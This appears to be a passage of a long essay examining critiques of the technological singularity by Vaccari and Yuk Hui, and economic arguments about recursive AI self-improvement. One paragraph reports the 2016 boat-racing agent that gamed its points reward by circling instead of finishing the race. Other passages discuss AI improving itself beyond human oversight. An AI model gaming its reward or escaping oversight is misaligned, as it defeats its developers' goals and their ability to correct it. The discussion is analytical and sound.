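Vaccari begins with an older theory called substantivism, which he takes mainly from the French thinker Jacques Ellul. Ellul held that modern technology grows by its own laws, whatever people intend, and that it has values built into it. Someone who drives a car or drinks from a styrofoam cup goes along with values they may never have chosen. Ellul meant this as a warning. Vaccari argues that Silicon Valley's writers kept the idea of technology as an independent force but dropped the warning and Ellul's distinction between technology and nature. He calls the result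 "neosubstantivism".

In this picture, the singularity is the end of history because technology completes its evolution at the same point as human beings fulfil their cosmic destiny. Vaccari says that progress "accelerates to infinity" there, but he is wrong about Kurzweil, who expects very fast but finite growth. Vaccari's political point does not depend on this error. If the great change is coming anyway, people need not worry about who holds power now or how much damage industry does. He quotes Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president for the Transhumanist Party and wrote that what we are doing to the planet matters less than what we are achieving as a species on the way to a transhumanist age. As in Fukuyama's end of history, capitalism has no rival left, but now it can also expand into space.

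Vaccari next explains how technology came to look like a force of nature. Kurzweil says that every evolutionary process grows exponentially and that technology is one such process. Vaccari connects this with economists since the eighteenth century who described the market as a self-regulating mechanism. Michael Rothschild's book *Bionomics* calls capitalism a living ecosystem that nobody planned. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, describes the world's machines as a single organism, a seventh kingdom of nature. On such a view, a government that regulates technology is interfering with evolution. Vaccari objects that a few powerful people, mostly men, direct the process. He points to everyday headlines such as "Technology will change the way we live", which leave those people out.

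This is a sound criticism of Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns treats technical progress as a continuation of biological evolution. It doesn't apply to Good's argument, which depends on someone deciding to build the machine.

Vaccari then asks who benefits from the story. He says it is vague enough to cover any new product, from brain implants to laboratory-grown meat, and that it keeps investors hopeful when markets fall. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started Singularity University in 2008 and ran a programme there for new companies. Google later hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering. Vaccari adds that a successful prophet picks a date late enough to avoid being refuted by events but early enough that the audience expects to live to see it.

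Kurzweil's dates are a partial test of this. In 2024 he still gave 2029 as the year for human-level machine intelligence, so he could be proved wrong within about three years. A forecaster who cared only about keeping an audience would probably have postponed the date as it approached. Kurzweil can be sincere and still be useful to investors, but his usefulness to them is no evidence that he is wrong.

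Vaccari's last main claim is that the singularity is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy, because belief in it drives the technological change it predicts. The history of computer chips shows how this can happen. From the 1990s, semiconductor companies published joint "roadmaps" that set out what each part of the industry would have to achieve to keep Moore's law going, and suppliers planned their investments around them. The regularity that Kurzweil attributed to a law of evolution was therefore partly the result of planning. This counts heavily against his explanation of progress, but not against his forecast, since the chips did improve. Physical limits also restricted what planning could achieve. In the mid-2000s, clock speeds largely stopped rising, although the industry had planned for further increases.

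As an alternative, Vaccari turns to Simondon, who thought that markets often hold technology back and compared the human role among machines to that of an orchestra conductor. The comparison describes a workshop or a factory well, but it assumes that machines will keep needing humans to coordinate them, which people who expect superintelligence deny.

Vaccari mentions Bostrom as a "soft" transhumanist who hoped that enhancement could be good for most people. Vaccari thinks this humane version has failed and given way to one based only on claims of inevitability. He cites Bostrom's essays on enhancement but not *Superintelligence*, published six years earlier, in which Bostrom argued that the default outcome might be ruin. Vaccari therefore doesn't discuss people who believe in an intelligence explosion and want to stop it.

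### Salvation stories and warnings

This omission leads to an objection to Hui's critique as a whole. A salvation story makes people trust the future and discourages them from interfering, whereas a warning is meant to make them interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares's title is conditional, as Good's argument is. Showing that Kurzweil offers false comfort does not show that Yudkowsky's alarm is false. It may even help Yudkowsky, who also wants people to stop treating superintelligence as their destiny.

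The difference became more obvious in 2026, when people who build these systems asked for a slower pace. In June, Anthropic proposed creating a way to enforce and monitor an optional pause or slowdown, in case AI began to improve itself beyond human oversight. Laboratory staff called for slower development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He wanted companies to let in outside evaluators, coordinate how fast they advance, and support cooperation between governments. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first of these steps and that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI.

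Amodei believes that something close to Good's process has begun, and concludes that people should control its speed. He is also optimistic about what AI could do, and wrote in 2024 that powerful AI might fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. His company sells AI, so critics can reasonably ask whether his warnings advertise its power or would slow his competitors more than his own company. But neither suspicion implies that he thinks the outcome is already fixed, because if he did, he would have no use for evaluators.

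Hui came closest to replying in 2023, when he wrote that techno-optimism and cultural pessimism "meet in their projection of an apocalyptic end". Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Hui doesn't mention the letter, but the first of his closing proposals begins "Instead of suspending the development of AI". He also observed that trains, cars and aeroplanes caused great fear when they were new, and that few people now worry about losing control of them.

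The history of the AI safety movement gives Hui some support. Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky started his institute in 2000 to bring about the singularity, and only later decided that it would probably kill everyone. Thiel was among the institute's early donors. Warnings about the singularity, as well as hopes for it, may have helped to make the prophecy self-fulfilling. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of general AI, by interesting people in it and helping the laboratory DeepMind to get funding.

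The public language is similar. Douthat's (2025) New York Times interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts very rapid progress, is titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Douthat opens by asking whether human beings will merge with "some kind of machine god" or be killed by their own creation. Even people who find the laboratories' proposals too timid write this way. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* dismisses the June proposal as "a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse" and compares it to a complaint from a committee room as the dinosaurs' asteroid approaches.

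But people who share an image of the end can have different attitudes to it. According to The New York Review of Books, a book by the critic Adam Kirsch discusses transhumanists alongside environmental pessimists who think human extinction is the planet's only hope. The pairing works because both groups are ready to see humanity as we know it disappear, whereas Yudkowsky is not. The two sides have also become enemies. According to The Washington Post, Thiel said in private lectures in 2025 that the Antichrist of our century would be someone who wants to stop science, and he gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples.

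A defender of Hui could find a Christian precedent even for people who want to delay the end. The Second Letter to the Thessalonians mentions a power that restrains the "man of lawlessness", and Carl Schmitt based a theory of empire on this idea. But if Hui's theory covers both those who hurry towards the end and those who try to delay it, it cannot help anyone choose between them.

Hui's comparison with earlier machines is no better a reply. Flying became safe because investigators studied crashes and governments refused to certify dangerous aircraft, which is closer to what Amodei asks for than to leaving development alone. The comparison is also weak because nobody expected an aeroplane to design its successor. The interviewer in *How to Stop an AI Apocalypse* handles the historical comparison more carefully. He says people have always expected some great force to destroy them, such as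 a flood sent by God, and he is usually sceptical of such claims. After talking to Soares he was undecided, because he had heard an argument about machines that he could not answer by pointing to past fears of floods.

One possible objection to the warnings is that they direct attention to the wrong problem. A *Book Review* of Hui's *Kant Machine* calls the book a rigorous counterweight to popular writing on AI safety. The reviewer is less worried about "the machine that wakes up" than about overburdened people who hand their moral judgements to a fluent system. That danger already exists. But Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that pursues its goals very effectively, not one that wakes up, and a society could face both dangers at once.

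Hui's reply therefore doesn't answer the objection. It shows that optimists and pessimists imagine the future in similar ways, but the objection was that only one group offers comfort. To justify rejecting a pause, he would have to argue that the danger is small or that a pause would make it worse. The 2023 essay begins such an argument with the claim that machines so far handle only the form of language and not its content. Whether that claim is true depends on how the machines work.

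## What does Hui say about how AI works?

Hui's claim that ChatGPT had mastered form but not content comes from a theory of machines he developed before ChatGPT existed. He thinks the idea that a machine only follows rules describes eighteenth-century machines better than today's. This makes him an unusual critic of the singularity, because philosophers who doubt that computers could match human intelligence often argue that computers only follow rules.

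### From clocks to feedback

Hui starts from a contrast in Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant wrote that one wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, and that a watch cannot replace a missing part. A tree grows its own leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Hui calls the watch's kind of order "mechanism." It rests on linear causality, a chain of causes and effects that never loops back. In an organism, the parts and the whole depend on each other.

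The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* summarizes a July 2026 interview in which Hui says that a clock stops when a single gear is missing, while a spider that loses two legs regains its balance and keeps walking.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener blurred this contrast in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. A cybernetic machine measures the effect of its actions and uses the measurement to correct what it does next. Wiener thought such machines shared something important with living things. A film of the planets would still obey Newton's laws if run backwards, but the French philosopher Henri Bergson had argued that life happens in a different, irreversible kind of time. Wiener replied that modern automata exist in Bergson's time too. He dismissed the old quarrel over whether life is a mechanism as one of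 the "badly posed questions".

In *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), Hui generalizes Wiener's idea. In *On Recursivity and Contingency*, the unedited text of his 2019 interview with Hui, Lovink quotes the book's definition of recursivity as a "looping movement of returning to itself in order to determine itself", open at every turn to chance events. Hui tells him that the process is like a spiral in which every loop is different. He says chance events can wreck a linear machine, but a recursive one needs them to develop. He considers machine learning recursive. A spam filter, for example, can improve because people keep sending messages that its designers did not foresee.

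Hui does not think such a process has to end anywhere in particular. *Yuk Hui’s Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown*, Erkan's (2020) review of the book, quotes Hui's remark that the goal of a feedback process is "a constant self-regulatory process" rather than a fixed point. His concept of recursivity therefore does not entail a singularity.

Hui conflates two differences between the clock and the spider. The spider corrects its balance, which is feedback, but it also has six legs left, which is redundancy. A thermostat has feedback without redundancy, and it fails as completely as a clock if its sensor breaks. The line between mechanical and cybernetic machines is also less sharp than the contrast suggests. Hui partly admits this when he mentions that James Watt used feedback in his steam engines. Watt's governor was a pair of metal balls that swung outwards as the engine sped up, which partly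 closed the steam valve. Each piece pushed or pulled the next, as in a clock. Feedback is a way of arranging mechanisms, and it probably doesn't need a new kind of causality.

Hui draws a political conclusion. People who disliked industrial society used to look to organic thinking, such as ecology, for a remedy, but he argues that this no longer works if machines have themselves become organic. In 2019 he described technical systems as an "organizing inorganic" that arranges human lives, and he saw the same totalizing tendency in projects ranging from social credit to "the fanatic super intelligence". He worried that machines would fit everything into one system, and he took no comfort in the thought that they were too simple to do so.

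### Minsky against Dreyfus

In *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence*, Hui (2021) applies the distinction between mechanism and organism to a dispute between Marvin Minsky and Hubert Dreyfus. Minsky, a founder of AI research, tried to give computers common sense by writing knowledge down in a structured form. In the 1970s he proposed "frames", outlines of typical situations with slots to fill in. His frame for a child's birthday party had slots for the present, the games and the cake. Dreyfus, a philosopher who followed Heidegger, argued that people at a party draw on their bodies, habits and concerns rather than consult an outline, and can see that a present is unsuitable without a rule about presents. He also argued that a list of rules would need further rules about when to apply it.

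Hui presents the dispute as one between mechanism and organism to show the limit of Dreyfus's critique. An argument against machines that apply explicit rules does not carry over easily to machines that learn from examples. Dreyfus saw this himself. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart wrote that neural networks might avoid some failings of the rule-based approach. They added that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared human needs and had something like a human body.

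This reply does little to weaken the case for the singularity, because a machine that generalizes differently from people may still outperform them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million chess positions a second, although Dreyfus was right that no grandmaster plays that way.

Hui also discusses Minsky's remark that there is no generally accepted theory of intelligence and that AI is only one way of modelling it. Hui wants to broaden the concept of intelligence. He connects technodiversity with "noodiversity", a diversity of ways of thinking, and brings in the twentieth-century Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan. Kant held that humans know things only as they appear to the senses. Only a divine mind, he thought, could have intellectual intuition, or direct knowledge of things as they are. Mou argued that the Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions all allow humans to attain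 such knowledge.

If Mou is right, some of what people have valued as intelligence is not problem-solving, and a machine could improve at solving problems forever without getting closer to it. That is a good reason not to call such a machine more intelligent in every sense. But it might still be better than people at designing machines, which is all Good's argument requires.

### Form without content

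In his 2023 essay, Hui discusses the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room of 1980 is still the best-known argument that computers do not understand. Searle imagines himself in a room with a set of instructions in English. People push Chinese writing under the door, and he follows the instructions to send back Chinese answers that seem to come from someone who knows the language. He knows no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

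Hui objects that Searle's argument fits a computer that works like an eighteenth-century automaton, such as the Digesting Duck, a mechanical bird that appeared to eat grain and excrete it. He says Searle ignores the recursive calculation that today's machines perform. He supports this with the work of Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who in the 1930s produced equivalent definitions of what can be computed, one of which uses recursive functions. Hui agrees with Noam Chomsky and two co-authors that ChatGPT is "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", but thinks it also does more than that.

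These results do not help Hui against Searle. They imply that any ordinary computer program, including the rule-following programs Searle had in mind, computes a recursive function in the mathematical sense. Adding learning does not help either. A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions. With enough paper and an enormous amount of time, Searle could do them by hand and adjust the numbers after every mistake, and he still would not know any Chinese. He gave a similar answer in 1980 to critics who proposed simulating the brain of a Chinese speaker.

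Searle's argument is compatible with the singularity for another reason. He assumed from the start that the Chinese room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. An intelligence explosion requires machines to produce good designs, whether or not they understand them.

Hui draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that machines have their own kind of intentionality, the property of being about something, as a map is about a place. Hui does not say that machines lack meaning. He credits ChatGPT with an apparent mastery of syntax and semantics, "but not yet the content". He regards machines' self-correction as a basic but purely formal kind of reflection, so he made dealing with content a condition of any move towards a singularity.

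Hui does not define content, so it is hard to know when a machine would meet this condition. He can't mean the meanings of words, because he says ChatGPT appears to have mastered semantics. He may mean getting a subject right. In that case a model deals with content when it writes a program that runs, or a proof that a checking program accepts. People can test for this, and a verdict on ChatGPT in June 2023 is weak evidence about later models. Or he may mean that the subject has to matter to the machine, as Dreyfus might have said. No performance test could settle that, but then it is unclear why a machine would need content to design a better one.

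In 2023 Hui was cautious about setting permanent limits on what AI can do. Smith had argued in 2019 that AI can reckon but cannot judge, and Hui answered that it was "hard to say how much longer such a distinction can hold". In 2026 he set a firmer limit, though specifically on moral judgement.

### Cartesian, Humean and Kantian machines

In *Kant Machine*, Hui (2026) asks whether machines can be intelligent, whether they can be moral, and whether there is an algorithm for perpetual peace. He first sorts AI by the philosophers it resembles. Rule-based AI is Cartesian, because Descartes and other rationalists wanted to derive knowledge from principles by reasoning. Data-driven AI is Humean, after David Hume, who thought we expect the sun to rise because it always has. A Cartesian spam filter might block every message containing the word "lottery", while a Humean one would count how often the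 word has occurred in messages that people marked as spam, and calculate the probability that a new message is spam.

421's *The Philosophy Behind Artificial Intelligence*, a magazine essay on the book, describes the limits of both kinds of machine. A Cartesian machine cannot go beyond the rules its makers gave it, and a Humean machine cannot predict anything unlike its data. Kant took a middle path between the two philosophies, holding that the mind supplies the forms of knowledge, such as space, time and causality, while experience supplies the material. Hui thinks Kant's account still helps to explain how current systems learn.

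The cultural theorist Alex Taek-Gwang Lee (2026) criticises this scheme in *The Thinking Machine*, a response to Hui published on 31 July. Lee points out that the first neural networks were already logical machines. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described them in 1943, using a simplified neuron that either fires or does not. If a neuron has two inputs and fires only when both are active, it computes "A and B". If one active input is enough, it computes "A or B". An input that prevents firing provides "not". Such a network is an example of connectionism, which Hui calls Humean, but it carries out the kind of reasoning he calls Cartesian.

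A modern transformer also combines the two. Before training, engineers choose the architecture, the way of dividing text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the measure of error. The data then determine the weights. Lee finds this more genuinely Kantian, since the network can only process data according to conditions set by its own organization. But the comparison with Kant is also limited, because Kant believed the forms of experience were necessary and the same for all human beings, whereas an engineer can change an architecture to see whether it works better.

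In the July interview, Hui criticized the assumption that larger datasets automatically produce machines that know more. He mentioned Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", about a man who cannot forget anything and so cannot generalize. Funes is bothered that people use the same word for a dog seen from the side and for the same dog seen from the front a minute later.

Engineers call a similar failure overfitting. A network with enough room to store all its training examples may get each of them right and then fail on new ones, so researchers test it on examples kept out of training. More data is a common remedy. DeepSeek's engineers trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 22 tokens for each parameter. The model does not have room to store all that text word for word, so it can do well only by picking up regularities. Hui is right that data alone is not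 enough, because a badly designed network can waste any amount of it. But the story of Funes does not describe well what happens when a well-designed network gets more data.

### The Kantian moral test

Hui's account of morality depends on Kant's distinction between two kinds of judgement. In a determinative judgement we already have the rule and apply it to a case, as a magistrate does with a speeding driver. In a reflective judgement we have only the case and must look for the rule, as a naturalist does on finding an animal that fits no known species. Kant's main example is beauty, because we have no rule for deciding which paintings are beautiful. Hui treats reflective judgement as a forerunner of recursivity, since it derives its own rules instead of receiving them.

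He then proposes a Kantian Moral Test. Turing had suggested judging whether a machine can think by whether people can tell its written conversation from a human's. A moral version of his test would check whether a machine could pass for human when discussing right and wrong. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, Hui rejects imitation as a standard and asks, "is a machine capable of being moral?" For Kant, moral action requires autonomy, which means giving oneself laws on the basis of reason. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, Hui holds that a machine by definition cannot do this, because it always follows rules imposed by someone else.

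Nobody could run this test the way people have run Turing's. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price. He may do it from duty or because it is good for business, and his customers can't tell which. Kant thought we can't be certain even about our own motives. If a definition settles the answer for machines, no experiment could change it. The test is more useful as a reminder that a machine can write excellent moral prose without being a moral agent.

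David Roome, who wrote the review in September 2026, accepts Hui's conclusion about machines but finds his account of human morality too "formal and solitary". Hui describes moral reasoning as happening almost entirely within one rational mind. Roome, writing as a practical theologian, replies that people develop judgement slowly, with other people and under the pressure of real situations. A chaplain who hands difficult cases to a chatbot may appear to follow all the ethical rules without developing convictions of her own. This is a reasonable criticism of Kant as well as of Hui, and it does not depend on what machines can do.

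Roome also reports that Hui claims AI remains bound to "mechanical and statistical operation". This is hard to reconcile with the July interview, in which Hui said that machines behave more and more organically without becoming human. Both statements can be true only if "mechanical" in the review means "not free" rather than "without feedback", which is what it meant in 2019.

### Is alignment the wrong question?

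In the same interview, Hui said that people debating alignment are asking the wrong question. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems follow human norms or intentions. Hui objected that norms differ between cultures and even within one country, and that following norms is not moral autonomy in any case. Lee agrees that values are contested, and concludes that alignment is a political matter of who negotiates the norms and who holds the companies to account.

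However, alignment can fail even when everyone agrees about what they want. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for the points it scored. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same targets again and again. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. The researchers all wanted it to win the race, and none of them had given it a rule about going in circles. It learned to do so in training because of the way they had chosen to score it.

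Hui's premise that machines cannot give themselves moral laws makes alignment more important, because a great deal then depends on which goals people give them and whether they actually pursue those goals. His argument works better against the hope that aligned machines could judge for us. He says people cannot outsource judgement, whether to weapons systems that select targets or to chatbots that tell us what we want to hear.

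Hui is also concerned about the people who build the machines. He recalls a 1914 address in which Bergson said that Germany had turned from a land of poetry into a land of machines without a matching growth in inner maturity. Hui sees a parallel in how Silicon Valley and China accelerated their AI ambitions in 2017. Bergson was a Frenchman describing a wartime enemy, so his history of Germany is not very reliable, but Hui's concern does not depend on it, because a government can acquire a weapon faster than it learns when to use it.

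The last part of *Kant Machine* applies similar reasoning to politics. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant hoped that republican constitutions, a federation of states and hospitality towards foreigners would bring lasting peace. Hui argues that no algorithm can resolve the conflicts between rival claims to universality, and he rejects the fantasy of a planetary superintelligence that calculates peace from above. He thinks peace has to come from people who keep revisiting and revising their political principles. Lee finds this the most persuasive use of recursivity in the book. He notes that Hui specifies no states or transition rules for his "algorithm" of peace, so the word is only a philosophical image.

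### One word for several operations

Lee mainly objects that Hui uses "recursivity" for operations that have little in common. According to Lee, Hui describes recursivity as the "soul" of generative AI and traces a continuous development from feedback to learning to reflection. In each of these, something depends on an earlier state, but small examples show how different the operations are.

In 2019 Hui illustrated recursion with the function f(x) = f(x − 1) + a, which calls itself. To calculate f(3), the computer must first calculate f(2), which requires f(1), which requires f(0). The programmer has to supply a value for f(0), or the calls would never stop. If f(0) is 0 and a is 5, then f(3) is always 15, because the function takes in no chance events and does not learn.

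A thermostat does respond to chance events. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees and then opens a window. When the temperature falls to 18, the thermostat turns on the heating until the room is back at 20. It will still respond the same way after ten winters.

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, changes the machine itself. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y = wx, and suppose that w is 3. The training example is x = 2, y = 10. The model predicts 6, so the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is

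2x(wx − y) = 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16

The slope is negative, so a larger weight will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 3 − 0.1 × (−16) = 4.6. The model now predicts 9.2, and the squared error has fallen to 0.64. Training a language model involves a very large number of such steps, which adjust billions of weights.

The finished model generates text by a different loop. Given "The cat sat on the", it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 40 per cent for "mat" and 10 per cent for "sofa". The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

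The weights normally stay fixed during this process. If a user mentions that her sister is called Ana, the model can use the name later in the conversation because it is in the text. In a new conversation, the model can't access the name unless the company's software saved it and inserts it again. The company may train a later model on the conversation, but Lee points out that an institution does this, and the model does not transform itself.

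| Operation | What returns | What changes | Who or what sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive function | The result of a smaller case | Nothing in the rule | The programmer |
| Thermostat | The measured temperature | The heating | The person who sets the dial |
| Gradient descent | The error | The weights | The developers' data and measure of error |
| Next-token generation | The text so far | The text | The earlier training and the user's request |

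Only gradient descent comes close to meeting both parts of Hui's definition, because examples that nobody arranged in advance change the system that learns from them. Even then, the developers decide what counts as an error. Hui noted in 2023 that learning machines still need people to tell right decisions from wrong ones, and that companies hire cheap labour in developing countries to do it. Lee worries that talk of recursivity hides these workers, along with the companies' decisions and energy use.

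Hui could reply that generation is more than repetition even when the weights are fixed. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, that a transformer can solve more problems when it can write out intermediate steps than when it must answer immediately. It does this by going back to its own earlier results, which is close to what Hui means by returning to itself.

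Lee also objects that no amount of recursion produces freedom. He takes this from Kant, who said that a being whose every thought follows from earlier events has only the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. A language model is far more complicated, and its designers often can't predict what it will write, but Lee argues that neither fact means that it acts on a law of its own.

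Hui seems to agree about this, since he denied that machines have moral autonomy in an interview published two days before Lee's response. Their disagreement is over whether feedback, learning and reflection are stages of one development. Hui's page at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *prof.dr. Y (Yuk) Hui*, lists his recent work up to 4 August 2026 but no reply to Lee.

### Can recursive machines speed themselves up?

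Hui's theory means that he cannot reject an intelligence explosion on principle by arguing that computers are elaborate clocks, though he does not discuss this consequence. In a 2023 essay, he wrote that a linear mechanism such as a watch cannot reason exponentially faster unless someone radically improves its hardware. He did not say that recursive machines can speed up in this way, but the contrast would have little point if they couldn't, and later in the essay he calls recursive machines the key to understanding how AI develops.

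His contrast is too simple, however, because programmers can make a rule-following computer much faster without changing its hardware. A program that looks for a name in an alphabetical list of a million by starting at the top may need a million steps. A program that starts in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats this with what remains needs at most about 20.

Recursion can also make a program slower. In the Fibonacci sequence, which starts with 1 and 1, every later number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program that applies this definition directly needs 832,039 additions to calculate the thirtieth number, because it keeps recalculating the earlier ones. A loop that stores the last two numbers needs only 28 additions.

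Whether a recursive process grows exponentially depends on what happens at each step. Hui's function adds the same amount every time, so if it starts at 100 and adds 10 per step, it reaches 200 after ten steps and 600 after fifty. A process more like a thermostat, which closes half the remaining gap to a target of 200 at each step, is almost at 200 after ten steps and then hardly changes. A process that adds a tenth of its current value at each step reaches about 259 after ten steps and more than 11,700 after fifty.

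All three processes are recursive, but only the last grows like an intelligence explosion, and only if every step continues to add a tenth. If improvements become harder to find, the percentage may shrink, and growth may become very slow. Hui doesn't estimate how quickly this would happen to AI, and it can't be estimated from the concept of recursivity.

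## What are the technical arguments for rapid AI progress?

Good's inference that better designers would build better machines doesn't establish how much better each machine would be or how long the next one would take. Later arguments for very rapid progress are attempts to estimate both. Some are based on extending trends in computing, or on working out what would have to be true of intelligence for progress to be that fast. The most recent ones treat AI research as an industry whose inputs and output economists can measure.

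### Good's inference and Kurzweil's curve

The inference needs only two premises: that people will build a machine better than themselves at every intellectual activity, and that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow requires more than these premises. If each new machine took ten times as much work to design as the last, progress would slow down unless the designers also became ten times more productive each time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence and reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

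Good also expected computers to switch perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", doing very many things at once (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). The chips that run today's AI are parallel in this way. Good was perceptive about the engineering, but this has no bearing on whether each improvement would lead to further improvements.

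Eden notes that Kurzweil measures acceleration by the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil followed this number through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and argued that a new technology took over whenever an old one reached its limits. To reach his dates, he combined this argument with an estimate that about 10^16 calculations per second would match a human brain, and with the premise that software would follow once scientists had studied the brain closely enough.

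Because computing power grows exponentially, Kurzweil's dates are not very sensitive to his estimate of the brain's computing power. If the computing power that a thousand dollars buys doubles every two years, an estimate that is a hundred times too low would delay the dates by fewer than seven doublings, or about 13 years. The dates depend much more on whether the trend continues and whether the software is ready in time.

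Chalmers doubted that the software would come soon. He wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Kurzweil's view has held up better than this suggests, because computing power helped researchers find the software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that GPT-3 was basically a larger version of GPT-2, trained with more computing power and more text. GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent, whereas GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code.

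But a steady doubling gives no reason to expect a break at any particular date. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden summarizes, measures the energy that flows through a given mass of matter in galaxies, animals and aeroplanes. He accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may emerge, but he sees no reason to rank its emergence above earlier steps. Kurzweil can get from a smooth curve to a break only by assuming that machines take over the research, which relies on Good's argument.

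### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers divides the case into three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after. The amplification premise is that this AI will soon lead to superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

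Chalmers supports equivalence by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would count as AI. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Critics can deny that the brain is a machine or that engineers could copy evolution's route. They cannot object that the simulation might lack understanding, because Chalmers measures intelligence here only by what a system does.

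An AI can be extended to greater intelligence only if people can improve the method that produced it. Human reproduction does not meet this condition, because parents already produce human-level intelligence but have no reliable way of producing geniuses by doing the same thing better. Brain simulation does not meet it either, because a more accurate simulation is only a more accurate copy. Machine learning does, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

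Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the improvement halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process. He answers that small differences in ability can have very large effects, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. A single comparison between two humans is weak evidence for a claim about many generations of machines.

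Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that general intelligence exists. This version requires only an ability that helps a system build other systems with more of that ability, and a link between the ability and something people care about. Programming might be an example. A system that programs better than its makers could write a system that programs better still, and if better programming goes along with better scientific reasoning, scientific reasoning would improve too. How closely such abilities are linked in machines is an empirical question that he leaves open.

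### AI that does AI research

Eth and Davidson base their argument on a job rather than on intelligence. They ask what would happen if AI could do everything that the remote employees of a leading AI company do, from choosing research questions to testing new systems. They assume that the amount of hardware stays fixed, because sceptics often object that nobody can build chip factories in a few weeks, and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. By software they mean everything except the hardware, including network structure, training methods and data.

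The argument depends on AI supplying far more research labour than people do. Training a model takes much more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the hardware used to train a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Under the usual rules for scaling language models, a project with four times the computing power would train a model about twice as large and could then run about twice as many copies of it.

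These copies may do less work than the same number of human experts. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one, then ten million copies do the work of a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect AIs to need less computation for the same work as software improves. Their rough guess is that the extra labour could cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two.

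Progress then keeps accelerating only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research. In one toy example, an AI writes one scientific paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they require only three papers and then four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but only in the second does the workforce grow faster than the difficulty, and the doubling times there add up to a limit of eight months.

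### The model behind the argument

Economists express the same race in an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

dA/dt = c · S^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software capability, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, S is research input, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0, a given amount of research always raises A by the same percentage, and if β is larger, that percentage shrinks as A grows.

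The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times software capability (A) doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When λ is 1, the equation implies that A grows in proportion to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β, once the starting level is relatively small. If β is 0.5, doubling cumulative research therefore multiplies A by 2², which is two doublings, so r is 2.

While people do the research, S depends on how many researchers companies hire. If AI does it on fixed hardware, S grows with A. Putting A in place of S gives

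dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

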